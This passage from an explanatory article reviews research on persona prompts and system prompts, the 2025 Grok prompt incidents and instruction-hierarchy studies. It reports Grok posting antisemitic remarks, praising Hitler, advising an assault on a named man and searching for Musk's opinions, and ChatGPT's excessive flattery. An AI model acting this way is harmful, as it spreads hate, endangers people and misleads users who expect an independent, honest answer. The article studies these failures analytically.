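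This effect depends on what the model learned in post-training. The two R1-distilled models refused almost nothing under any persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to distillation on data without safety examples, which removed the refusal behavior the original models had learned, so a persona could no longer bring it out.

### Open-ended answers

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, so researchers often use another model to judge the answers. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities without seeing which prompt had produced them.

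A generic expert prompt, such as "You are an expert economist", raised the rating for depth from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. Accuracy stayed at 4.05. In another version, software searched a collection of 38 detailed role descriptions and a second model chose the best match. This raised depth further, to 3.92, but clarity fell to 4.55 and accuracy to 4.01.

This trade-off doesn't show in the overall average scores, which were 4.39 without a role and 4.38 with the chosen one. The chosen role did slightly better on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and worse on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). Someone with chest pain may value a cautious, thorough reply, while someone asking how interest rates affect inflation may prefer a short one. The chosen roles also made replies much longer, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that judge models may favour length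 and professional vocabulary.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, ran a larger comparison with requests from real users. They took conversations in which someone had assigned the model a role, made a second version of each without the role, and added the same checkable constraints to both, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns. Software checked the constraints, and Qwen3.5 397B rated the other qualities from 1 to 5. The table gives each result first without the role, then with it.

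| Model | Constraints followed | Expert depth | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.9% / 52.4% | 2.56 / 3.55 | 3.24 / 3.55 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.3% / 53.4% | 2.84 / 3.76 | 3.55 / 3.88 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 80.3% / 53.2% | 2.93 / 3.91 | 3.74 / 4.14 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5% / 55.6% | 3.24 / 4.20 | 4.00 / 4.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% / 58.3% | 3.45 / 3.83 | 4.28 / 4.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% / 58.0% | 3.26 / 3.25 | 4.05 / 3.82 |
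| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% / 60.1% | 3.28 / 3.80 | 4.00 / 4.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% / 58.9% | 1.99 / 2.04 | 3.56 / 3.58 |

In the correctness column, most models score higher with a role, but this result depends on the judge. When Ji and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude models rescore 200 pairs, roles raised correctness scores with some judges and lowered them with others. Depth scores rose with every judge, and the gain remained after the researchers adjusted for length. Three human raters also agreed closely with the main judge on depth.

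In one example of this depth, a user asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries, with code examples. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. With the phrase "as a data scientist" added, its answer included a warning that the large amounts of fluid usually given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The depth rating rose from 1.0 to 4.2. A data scientist wouldn't necessarily know this about fluids, so the role seems to have made the answer more specific to the case rather than adding that profession's knowledge.

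More specific answers also give models more chances to make things up. Ji and colleagues counted the statistics, names and citations that models gave without support. Most models produced slightly more of these with a role, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for answer length. The raters didn't look anything up, so an unsupported item could still be correct.

### Opposite results on following instructions

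The largest effect in Ji and colleagues' tests was that adding a role cut the share of replies that met all the constraints by 17 to 30 percentage points. Software checked the replies, so a model judge can't have caused the fall, and longer replies don't explain it either. Oddly, all eight models, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-5.4, scored between 52% and 60% with a role, compared with 75% to 89% without one. Some feature of the prompts with roles may have made certain constraints hard for any model to meet. The roles were also part of the user's request, so putting them in a system prompt might have a different effect.

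Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, found the opposite. They induced personality traits by changing the activity of selected neurons instead of writing a prompt. Their ten personas were high and low settings of five traits, such as extraversion and openness. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, every persona raised the average score on IFEval, by 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points, but lowered the average score on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning problems. Low extraversion lowered the BBH average by 39.5 points.

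Opposite personalities moved these scores in the same direction, so the intervention itself probably causes much of the effect. The traits still made some difference. Averaged over all models and tests, scores at the high and low settings differed by about 12 points for openness and 4 for neuroticism.

Chen and colleagues also compared five sizes of Qwen2.5. The effects on reasoning and arithmetic were largest in the 7-billion-parameter model and close to noise in the 14-billion-parameter one, while those on instruction following stayed large. Stronger models' reasoning may be harder to disturb, but a decline between two sizes in one family is weak evidence about models many times larger. Zheng and colleagues found that sensitivity to written personas didn't depend on model size.

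### Code for different users

A prompt can also describe the user rather than the model. Gupta and colleagues told two reasoning models that they were assisting a developer with a certain nationality, gender and level of experience, then gave them 1,055 programming problems. The 18 descriptions covered every combination of three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience. Hidden tests checked whether each program worked, so its style could not affect the score.

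Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of the problems without a description and 66.0% on average with one. All 18 descriptions gave lower scores, but Gupta and colleagues compared them all with the same single run of the neutral prompt. The average gap is only about 16 problems, and an unusually high score on that run would make every description look harmful. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the description of a junior, non-binary Indian developer had a significant effect, with an accuracy of 64.0%.

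GPT-OSS-120B appeared to show the reverse. It solved 36.7% of the problems without a description and 41.2% on average with one, and all 18 differences were significant. However, many of its answers were cut off for length. This happened to 275 answers with the neutral prompt and to between 177 and 228 with each description. The published percentages match a count that treats these answers as failures. Among completed answers, accuracy works out at about 50% without a description and 51% with one. This comparison isn't exact, because most of the unfinished answers were to hard problems, but they could account for most of the apparent gain.

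The replies' style changed far more. Gemini included a greeting linked to the user's culture, such as "Olá", in 65.6% of its outputs, and wrote at least four words in the user's presumed native language in about a third. Its code also scored lower on an index of how easy it is to maintain, especially when the prompt described a junior developer. The paper's abstract calls this effect negligible, but the detailed results class it as medium or large for all nine junior descriptions. The index depends partly on the number of lines, so longer explanations may have contributed to the lower scores. GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant change on the index.

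These figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use, because Gupta and colleagues tried five wordings of the description and chose the one that most reliably produced references to the user's background.

### Turning a character into decisions

A persona may fail to affect performance because the model doesn't work out what the character would do. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, tested this with a board game similar to Risk. Before the game, the model read one of 50 personas and set priorities, such as how strongly to prefer attacking the player with the most territory. A program then chose moves at random, weighted by those priorities.

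When GPT-4o set the priorities directly, a persona's rating as a strategic thinker barely correlated with its success in the game (0.08 and 0.05 in two runs). Licato and colleagues then had the model answer as the persona a questionnaire containing statements such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions." Fixed rules converted the answers into priorities, and the correlations rose to 0.49 and 0.40. In the first of these runs, a geopolitical strategist came first and a laughing young child last.

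The questionnaire seems to have linked character to strategy, which the model didn't do by itself. But every player in the tournament had a persona, so the results don't show whether any of them would beat a model without one. The method was also less reliable with smaller models. For Llama 3 8B, most of the correlations weren't significant.

### What counts as having no persona

A persona prompt also adds words, and models are sensitive to wording even when the meaning stays the same. To account for this, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more between personas than between paraphrases for all seven models and all five datasets. The content of a persona must therefore matter to some extent, though greater variation doesn't mean better answers.

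The measured loss of accuracy from a persona can also change by several points depending on which system prompt researchers treat as neutral. Many chat models come with a default system prompt, and Qwen2.5's already calls the model a helpful assistant. Hu and colleagues kept these defaults in their main comparison but also tried an empty system prompt, which lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.4% to 64.0% and Qwen's only from 71.7% to 71.3%. A chat model replies as an assistant even with an empty system prompt, so a persona prompt replaces or modifies an existing character.

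### Imitation, reasoning or distraction

One explanation for these effects is that the model imitates what the named speaker would say. A model prompted to be a child should then do worse on a physics exam than one prompted to be a physicist. *Playing Pretend* supports half of this prediction, since personas with little knowledge often lowered scores but expert personas didn't reliably raise them. This makes sense because a model can write like someone with less knowledge than it has, but naming a profession in the prompt doesn't give it new facts. Post-training has presumably also taught the model to give the best answer it can without a persona.

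If personas work by triggering step-by-step reasoning, the choice of role should matter little, and the gains should be largest when a model would otherwise answer immediately. Kong's letter puzzle fits this well. Hu and colleagues found that almost any persona raised the R1-distilled models' ratings for reasoning and coding, and that expert personas matched to the task did little better than the average of all personas. They suggest that any long, structured prompt strengthens the reasoning these models learned in distillation. These ratings are uncertain by half a point to a point, about the size of many of the gains.

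A persona could also distract the model with irrelevant text. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that irrelevant details such as names or favourite colours often lowered performance, even in the largest models. Gupta and colleagues put the loss at up to 30%. Instructions to ignore such details helped only the most capable models. Hu and colleagues' MMLU results also fit this explanation, because matched personas lowered accuracy about as much as the average persona, and longer descriptions lowered it more than short ones.

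Hu and colleagues offer a related explanation, that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall. Their experiments can't distinguish this from distraction. Testing neutral text of the same length in place of the persona would help. The neutral text should lower accuracy as much as the persona does if the extra text is the problem, and less if the request to play a role is. Imitation is easier to rule out as the main cause of the MMLU losses they found, since a model that imitated an expert should do better in that expert's subject.

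### Current reasoning models

Models that reason before every answer gain little from a prompt that triggers reasoning, so gains like Kong's should be rare among them. The best direct evidence comes from the programming problems, which have objective tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average loss of 1.5 points was small and may reflect a baseline that was high by chance, and GPT-OSS-120B's gain largely disappears when unfinished answers are excluded. In both cases, though, the prompt described the user instead of telling the model to be an expert.

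Ji and colleagues tested assigned roles on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but their correctness ratings depend on the judge. GPT-5.4 is also several versions behind OpenAI's current models. The effect on style is better established, though not universal. The same role prompts gave answers from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash more expert depth, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers became no deeper and still met fewer of the user's constraints.

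## Grok's system prompt changes in 2025

In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI repeatedly edited the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot that replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags it. From May onward, xAI also published much of the prompt, so outsiders could compare the edits with the replies that followed. Persona studies mostly test prompts that no product uses, whereas these edits were a natural experiment on a public chatbot. xAI didn't make them for research, and nobody controlled what else changed at the same time.

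### An unauthorised edit in May

On 14 May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes one case in which a user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate. Grok's answer discussed attacks on farmers and did not mention baseball.

xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement, which describes an instruction to "provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI didn't release the wording. The line may have told Grok to raise the subject everywhere, or the model may have applied a narrower instruction too widely.

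In February, an xAI employee had already added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found the instruction by asking Grok for its reasoning, and xAI removed it.

After the May incident, xAI promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that the 16 May version told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In mid-May, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The general instruction to be skeptical may have caused this, but one reply that shares a word with the prompt is weak evidence.

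### The posts of 8 July

In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" when it wrote that right-wing political violence in the US had been more frequent and deadly. On 6 July, xAI published a rewritten prompt with instructions to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

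Two days later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also gave users advice on breaking into a named man's house and assaulting him. xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time and removed the line about politically incorrect claims that evening.

In a statement quoted by Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI attributed the behavior to old instructions that an update to other code had added to the prompt at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. xAI said the instructions stayed active for 16 hours and that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The programmer Simon Willison had at first suspected the new lines in the prompt.

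*Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the full statement, lists 11 added instructions. Many seem harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. xAI ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes, and blamed three instructions:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in its reply.
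- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat information from the post.

None of these lines mentions Jews, Hitler or violence. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engaging the user above its "core values" and to reinforce any leanings already in the thread, including hate speech. An instruction to match a post's tone, harmless in a reply to a recipe, makes the model produce more extremist content when the thread is full of extremist posts.

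After deleting the instructions, xAI reran the threads that had triggered the posts to confirm the problem was gone. Running the same thread with and without an instruction is a good way to isolate its effect, because the thread and the model's weights stay the same. But xAI published no counts or sample replies from these tests, and it had an interest in finding a cause it could easily remove.

### Gaps in the published prompts

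Willison points out that the line about offending people doesn't appear in the history of Grok's published prompts. Anyone who tried to reproduce the events of 8 July using the prompts on GitHub would therefore have used the wrong text. xAI updated the public files by hand, and Willison suggested publishing every new prompt automatically. In 2026, he described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

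The permission to make politically incorrect claims was probably not enough to cause the outburst. Grok 4, which xAI released on the night of 9 July, had a similar line in its prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that after its apology, xAI put the permission back into the revised prompts, now requiring "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". Neither prompt is known to have led to a repeat of the 8 July outburst. The comparison is imperfect, because Grok 4 was a new model and xAI had changed other lines.

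### Forty-one questions under old prompts

The New York Times tested the published edits more systematically, with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the reporters sent the questions through Grok's developer API with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. Any differences in the answers therefore could not come from threads on X or, provided that the same model answered every time, from changes in the weights.

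| Prompt version | Published change | Example or overall result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Be sceptical of mainstream authority and media | Declined to say whether the left or right had been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 July | Treat media viewpoints as biased; politically incorrect claims allowed | Answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents |
| 8 July | Permission for politically incorrect claims removed | Called the number of genders "potentially infinite" |
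| 11 July | Don't blindly trust secondary sources such as mainstream media | Said there are two genders; further right on more than half of the questions |

The answers that moved right by 11 July mostly concerned government or the economy. According to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), about a third of the answers had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, where they already leaned left.

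The number of questions that moved in each direction is weak evidence of an overall shift. If 21 answers had moved right and 14 left, for example, 35 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 31% of the time. But the Times examined thousands of answers, according to WUSF (2025), so the reporters must have asked each question many times, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the changes on individual questions.

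The reversals in Grok's answers are better evidence of the prompt's effect. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved the answers sharply to the left, and that this shift disappeared days later. The timing fits the removal of the permission on the evening of 8 July and the new prompt of 11 July. A business version of Grok, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

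The split between topics may come from the model's training. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) summarises earlier studies, which found that language models tend to be liberal on social issues and often libertarian on economic ones. The mid-July prompts told Grok to rely more on its own knowledge and values, which could have brought out this pattern. The business version's more neutral answers are some evidence against this explanation, because that version should show the model's trained leanings most directly.

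### Other explanations

Grok's replies on X also depended on what it read. In one reply, it wrote that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes a programmer who attributed Grok's shift to the new system prompt. But in *No, Grok, No* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a user who noted that the published prompts hadn't changed and suggested that the sources Grok retrieved were responsible. Both could be right if the published prompts lagged behind the live one.

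An edit can also change how the model treats its sources. Another user said that a large edit two days earlier had removed warnings about posts on X and search results. If so, the prompt and the retrieved text both shaped Grok's replies. Screenshots can't show how often Grok produced extremist replies, because people shared the worst ones and posts could contain hidden instructions.

xAI may have changed the model's weights too. In June, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training. After the July posts, xAI said that feedback from users let it "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved", as CBS News reported. Mowshowitz thought fine-tuning was the most likely cause, since he was confident that the published line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Willison quotes a similar objection from Ian Bicking, who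 added that even if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety than other companies.

These objections concern how far a prompt could push a well-trained model. The prompt could still have triggered the bad replies if Grok's post-training left such behaviour possible. The timing supports this explanation, because xAI noticed the replies within hours of the faulty update. Users also reported that Grok's private chat tab behaved normally, and xAI said the incident affected none of its other services. If those services used the same weights, the cause must be the public bot's instructions or the threads it read.

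An earlier case at OpenAI shows why a company's first diagnosis needs checking. When ChatGPT became too flattering in April 2025, an OpenAI employee said the launch had included a system message with unintended effects (quoted in Willison, 2025, *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*). OpenAI later concluded that several training changes had combined to cause the problem (The Decoder, *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*).

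### Telling an edit from random variation

A chatbot's answers vary even when nothing has changed. Kröger and Barkett use a statistical test to separate this variation from the effect of an edit:

1. Ask the same questions several times under the old prompt and under the new one.
2. Convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and average the vectors for each prompt.
3. Measure the cosine similarity of the two averages.
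4. For each question, shuffle the answers between the two groups and measure the similarity again. Repeat this many times.

The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the similarity is no higher than in the real data. If this happens in 12 of 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is 0.012, and the edit probably changed the answers.

With Grok 4 and its real system prompt, the test detected all 37 edits and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons without an edit. With three other models and short prompts, it detected 407 of 417 edits, with 5 false alarms in 183 comparisons. Some of these edits told the model to believe a particular conspiracy theory but not to mention it. The test still detected changes in the answers to general political questions, so the instruction affected answers on more than the subject it named.

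The test doesn't show whether an edit had the effect its author wanted. On a live service, it also can't distinguish a new prompt from new weights. This problem arose when *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two Grok releases on questions about abortion. Grok 3 took a position on the first question in at most 8% of its answers, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of strongly liberal users. Outsiders can't determine why the two releases differed, and Grok 3 is no longer available for further tests.

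### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Prompts can also correct behaviour they didn't cause. When users asked Grok 4 about controversial subjects, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering, although its system prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI said the model could identify xAI as its developer and looked for the company's or Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own.

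According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), asking Grok 4 who "you" support could trigger a search for Musk's posts, while asking who "one" should support led to a more detailed answer with a range of sources. A test with one fixed wording, like the 41 questions, may therefore miss behaviour that another wording would reveal.

On 13 July, xAI added a note to the prompt saying a fix to the underlying model was in progress. Two days later, xAI announced a new line requiring answers to "stem from your independent analysis" rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok (Willison, 2025).

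xAI had to correct another behaviour at the same time. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the events of 8 July and answered "MechaHitler". The old instructions were gone, but what Grok had written under them now reached a new model through search. xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them, and later added the words "even when asked".

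### A word limit that hurt coding

Well-tested edits can have side effects too. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic tried to make its coding agent, Claude Code, less wordy by adding an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls, when it runs a program or opens a file, and at most 100 words in its final response. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in weeks of internal testing, according to InfoQ (2026). Broader ablations later showed a 3% drop for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

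The fault was hard to find because two other changes had also made Claude Code worse, for different users and at different times. Anthropic says the word limit made results worse in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing that line alone might have missed the problem. The limit, meant only to make the agent less wordy, may have also cut plans and intermediate findings from the text between tool calls, leaving the model less information to attend to when it wrote the code.

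## When the system prompt conflicts with the user or with training

A developer's system prompt might ask for replies in English while the user asks for French. Coming first does not by itself give the developer's instruction priority. In ordinary text, later instructions often replace earlier ones, as in "Let's meet at six. Actually, make it seven." A model that has only learned to predict text might therefore reply in French. If the system prompt is to take priority, post-training has to teach the model to rank it higher.

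A system prompt can also conflict with habits the model learned in post-training, such as giving correct and helpful answers. The model may then fail to do what the prompt asks even when the user and developer want the same thing.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposes training models to rank the system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above the output of tools such as web searches. When two sources conflict in a training example, the reply that follows the higher-ranked one counts as correct. The model can then learn to treat the special tokens around each message as a sign of its rank.

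OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, lists six levels of authority:

1. Root: fixed rules in the Spec itself, which no message can override.
2. System: rules that only OpenAI can set, in the Spec or in its own system messages.
3. Developer: instructions from the company or person building a product on the model.
4. User: requests from the person using the product.
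5. Guideline: defaults that the context alone can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing.
6. No authority: tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

OpenAI reserves the system level of authority for itself, so what most developers call a system prompt has only developer authority. The model should collect every instruction that might apply, then discard any that conflicts with a higher-level instruction, looks like a mistake, or has been replaced by a later message at the same level. Order therefore matters only between instructions at the same level.

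OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. But the principle of controlling the side effects of the model's actions moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.

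The new version also says more about following the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, which makes some conflicts harder to settle by rank alone. A developer who wrote "Answer in English" may have meant it as a strict rule, or may not have expected a user to write in French.

The Spec describes a goal that OpenAI's models don't fully meet. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives several reasons. Training can lag behind changes to the Spec, can't cover every situation and sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident. A model can also give the right answer in training for the wrong reason, then act differently in a new situation. OpenAI's own tests show newer models complying better, though the company attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules. The tests cover the whole Spec, so a better overall score doesn't show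 how often a developer's instruction prevails over a user's.

### Ten sentences or fewer than five

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models follow the system prompt when it conflicts with the user's message in a harmless way. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible instructions, such as English or French, all capitals or all lowercase, and at least ten sentences or fewer than five. One instruction went in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, along with the task. Each combination was also tested with the two instructions swapped, for a total of 1,200 prompts. Software checked which instruction each reply followed.

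The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the instruction, first when it was the only instruction and then when it was in the system prompt and the user asked for the opposite. In the emphasised version, the system prompt also included "You must always follow this constraint". The last column averages six set-ups that differed in layout and in the length and detail of the prompts.

| Model | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict, emphasised | Average of six set-ups |
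|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 40.8 |

Each pair of conflicting instructions appeared both ways round, so a model that always wrote in lowercase, for example, regardless of the instruction's source, would obey the system prompt half the time. Scores near 10% therefore suggest that the smaller models favoured the user's instruction. That instruction came last and stood next to the task, either of which could have contributed to this preference. Repeating the task in the system prompt raised GPT-4o mini's score to 54.2% but lowered GPT-4o's to 31.3%.

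Some of these replies may reflect a reasonable reading of the system prompt. "Your response should contain at least 10 sentences" could be a default that the developer would let a user change. The emphasised version is much harder to read that way, but even with that version, only GPT-4o obeyed the system prompt more than half the time.

Models also had preferences of their own. To measure them, Geng and colleagues put both instructions in the user's message and calculated

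bias = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of replies that followed each instruction. If 60% of replies are in lowercase and 20% in capitals, the bias towards lowercase is 0.5. All six models preferred lowercase, longer replies by number of sentences, and leaving out requested keywords. On word count they differed, with Qwen preferring fewer than 50 words and Llama 3.1 8B more than 300.

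The models rarely mentioned the conflict. GPT-4o did so in 12.0% of replies. The published percentages match 144 such replies: 69 followed the system prompt, 1 followed the user and 74 followed neither. Llama 3.1 70B mentioned the conflict more often, in 20.3% of replies, but in those replies it followed the user more often than the system prompt. Geng and colleagues think GPT-4o's pattern comes from OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training. If so, the training shaped how GPT-4o responds to a conflict it has identified, without making it identify conflicts reliably.

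Telling models explicitly which instruction to follow worked much better than relying on the system prompt's status. Geng and colleagues labelled the instructions "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the models to follow the first if they conflicted. Llama 3.1 70B then obeyed Constraint 1 75.8% of the time when this rule was in the system prompt and 79.7% when it was in the user's message. All six models did better with the rule in the user's message. They could evidently apply a stated ranking, but hadn't learned to infer one from whether an instruction came from the system prompt or the user.

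Fine-tuning helped less consistently. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on four types of conflict and tested it on the other two. The model improved on some types but not on others.

All six models date from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often current models follow a system prompt. The tests also used single requests, and a system prompt may lose influence over a long conversation.

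### A six-year-old who knows the melting point of iron

A model told to play a six-year-old may still answer "1,538 degrees Celsius" when asked for the melting point of iron. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Steer Model beyond Assistant* to show how post-training can override a persona. Similarly, a model told to act as a medical assistant and refuse other subjects may still explain quantum mechanics. The system prompt does change the model's predictions in these cases, but not enough to overcome its trained tendency to respond as a knowledgeable, helpful assistant.

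Their method, called system prompt strength, increases that change while the model writes. It needs no training but does need access to the model's scores for every possible next token.

1. Run the model with the target system prompt, the user's message and the reply so far. Record the score of each possible next token before the softmax. Call these scores z_target.
2. Run the same model on the same message and reply with a default prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Call these scores z_default.
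3. Subtract the default scores from the target scores. The difference shows which tokens the target prompt makes more or less likely.
4. Multiply the difference by a number α and add it to the target scores.
5. Convert the result to probabilities, choose a token, add it to both versions of the text and repeat.

The probabilities at each step are

p = softmax( z_target + α (z_target − z_default) ).

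With α = 0, the model generates text as usual. If the two prompts give the same scores, changing α does nothing, so the method can't add behaviour that the system prompt has no tendency to produce.

Suppose the reply so far is "It melts when it's", and the next token could be "super", as in "super hot", or the first digit of 1,538. With the child prompt, the digit scores 3 and "super" scores 2, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. With the default prompt, the digit scores 4 and "super" scores 0. Setting α to 1 changes the child-prompt scores to 3 + (3 − 4) = 2 for the digit and 2 + (2 − 0) = 4 for "super". The probability of "super" rises to 0.88.

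The same calculation shows why a large α is risky. Suppose a third token makes no sense here and scores −6 with the child prompt and −12 with the default. Ordinarily it has a probability of about 1 in 11,000. With α = 2, its score becomes −6 + 2 × 6 = 6, the same as "super". The child prompt made this token relatively more likely, and the method amplifies that change even though the token is a bad choice under both prompts.

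### What amplification gains and costs

Dong and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. For IFEval, the team moved the formatting instructions into the system prompt. OffTopicEval measures whether a specialist assistant stays on topic. In the last two rows, the system prompt told the model to solve math problems as a weak or a strong student.

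| Measure | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on IFEval, strict scoring | 71.8% | 80.3% | 76.7% |
| Off-topic questions refused | 17.9% | 60.6% | 80.7% |
| On-topic questions accepted | 98.9% | 72.5% | 43.9% |
| Accuracy as a weak student | 43.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Accuracy as a strong student | 83.5% | 75.5% | 65.5% |

Llama's gain of 8.5 points on IFEval was the largest. The paper's text gives an average gain of 5.2 points, but the detailed results for the five models average about 3.1. With α at 2, the other four models did worse on IFEval than without amplification. Formatting rules don't conflict with being a helpful assistant, so a little amplification is enough and a lot mostly does harm.

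Amplification also made the wording of the system prompt matter less. With five versions of the same IFEval instructions, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without amplification and from 65.0% to 68.6% with amplification at α = 1.

The rise in off-topic refusals is less impressive than it seems, because a medical assistant that also rejects most medical questions isn't following its prompt any better. Dong and colleagues describe acceptance of on-topic questions as stable, but when the default prompt was used as the contrast, Llama went from accepting nearly all of them to rejecting more than half.

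A variant of the method largely avoids this. It subtracts the scores produced under a prompt describing the unwanted behaviour, here an overly helpful assistant that answers everything regardless of its role, instead of those produced under the default prompt. With α at 3, Llama's refusals of off-topic questions rose from 17.9% to 62.8%, the source of the paper's headline gain of 45 points, while its acceptance of on-topic questions fell only from 98.9% to 96.2%. Contrasting with this prompt probably isolates staying on topic, whereas contrasting with the default prompt also captures a general tendency to refuse. The effect varied by model, and Qwen2.5 7B accepted more on-topic questions but refused fewer off-topic ones.

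The method's best result came when the model played a weak student. Qwen2.5 14B originally solved 91.0% of the problems as a weak student and 92.5% as a strong one, so the persona had almost no effect. With α at 1, it solved 31.5% as a weak student and 90.0% as a strong one. With α at 2, the weak student's accuracy fell to 11.0%, but the strong student's also fell, to 75.5%, which suggests that some of the additional errors came from general damage rather than better role-play. Lower accuracy alone also doesn't show that the model makes the mistakes a real student would.

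Dong and colleagues recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1 and raising it only if the model still ignores the prompt. Running the model with two system prompts roughly doubles the computation, and each run needs its own cache entries for the conversation.

### Training for correct answers

Post-training can also change how strongly a model responds to personas in general. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes solutions to problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes correct solutions more likely. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that RLVR makes accuracy depend less on the persona but can also make the model express the persona less strongly.

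The persona stability score measures how steady a model is by dividing its accuracy under the worst persona by its accuracy under the best. A model that solves 40% of problems as a carpenter and 80% as a mathematician scores 0.5.

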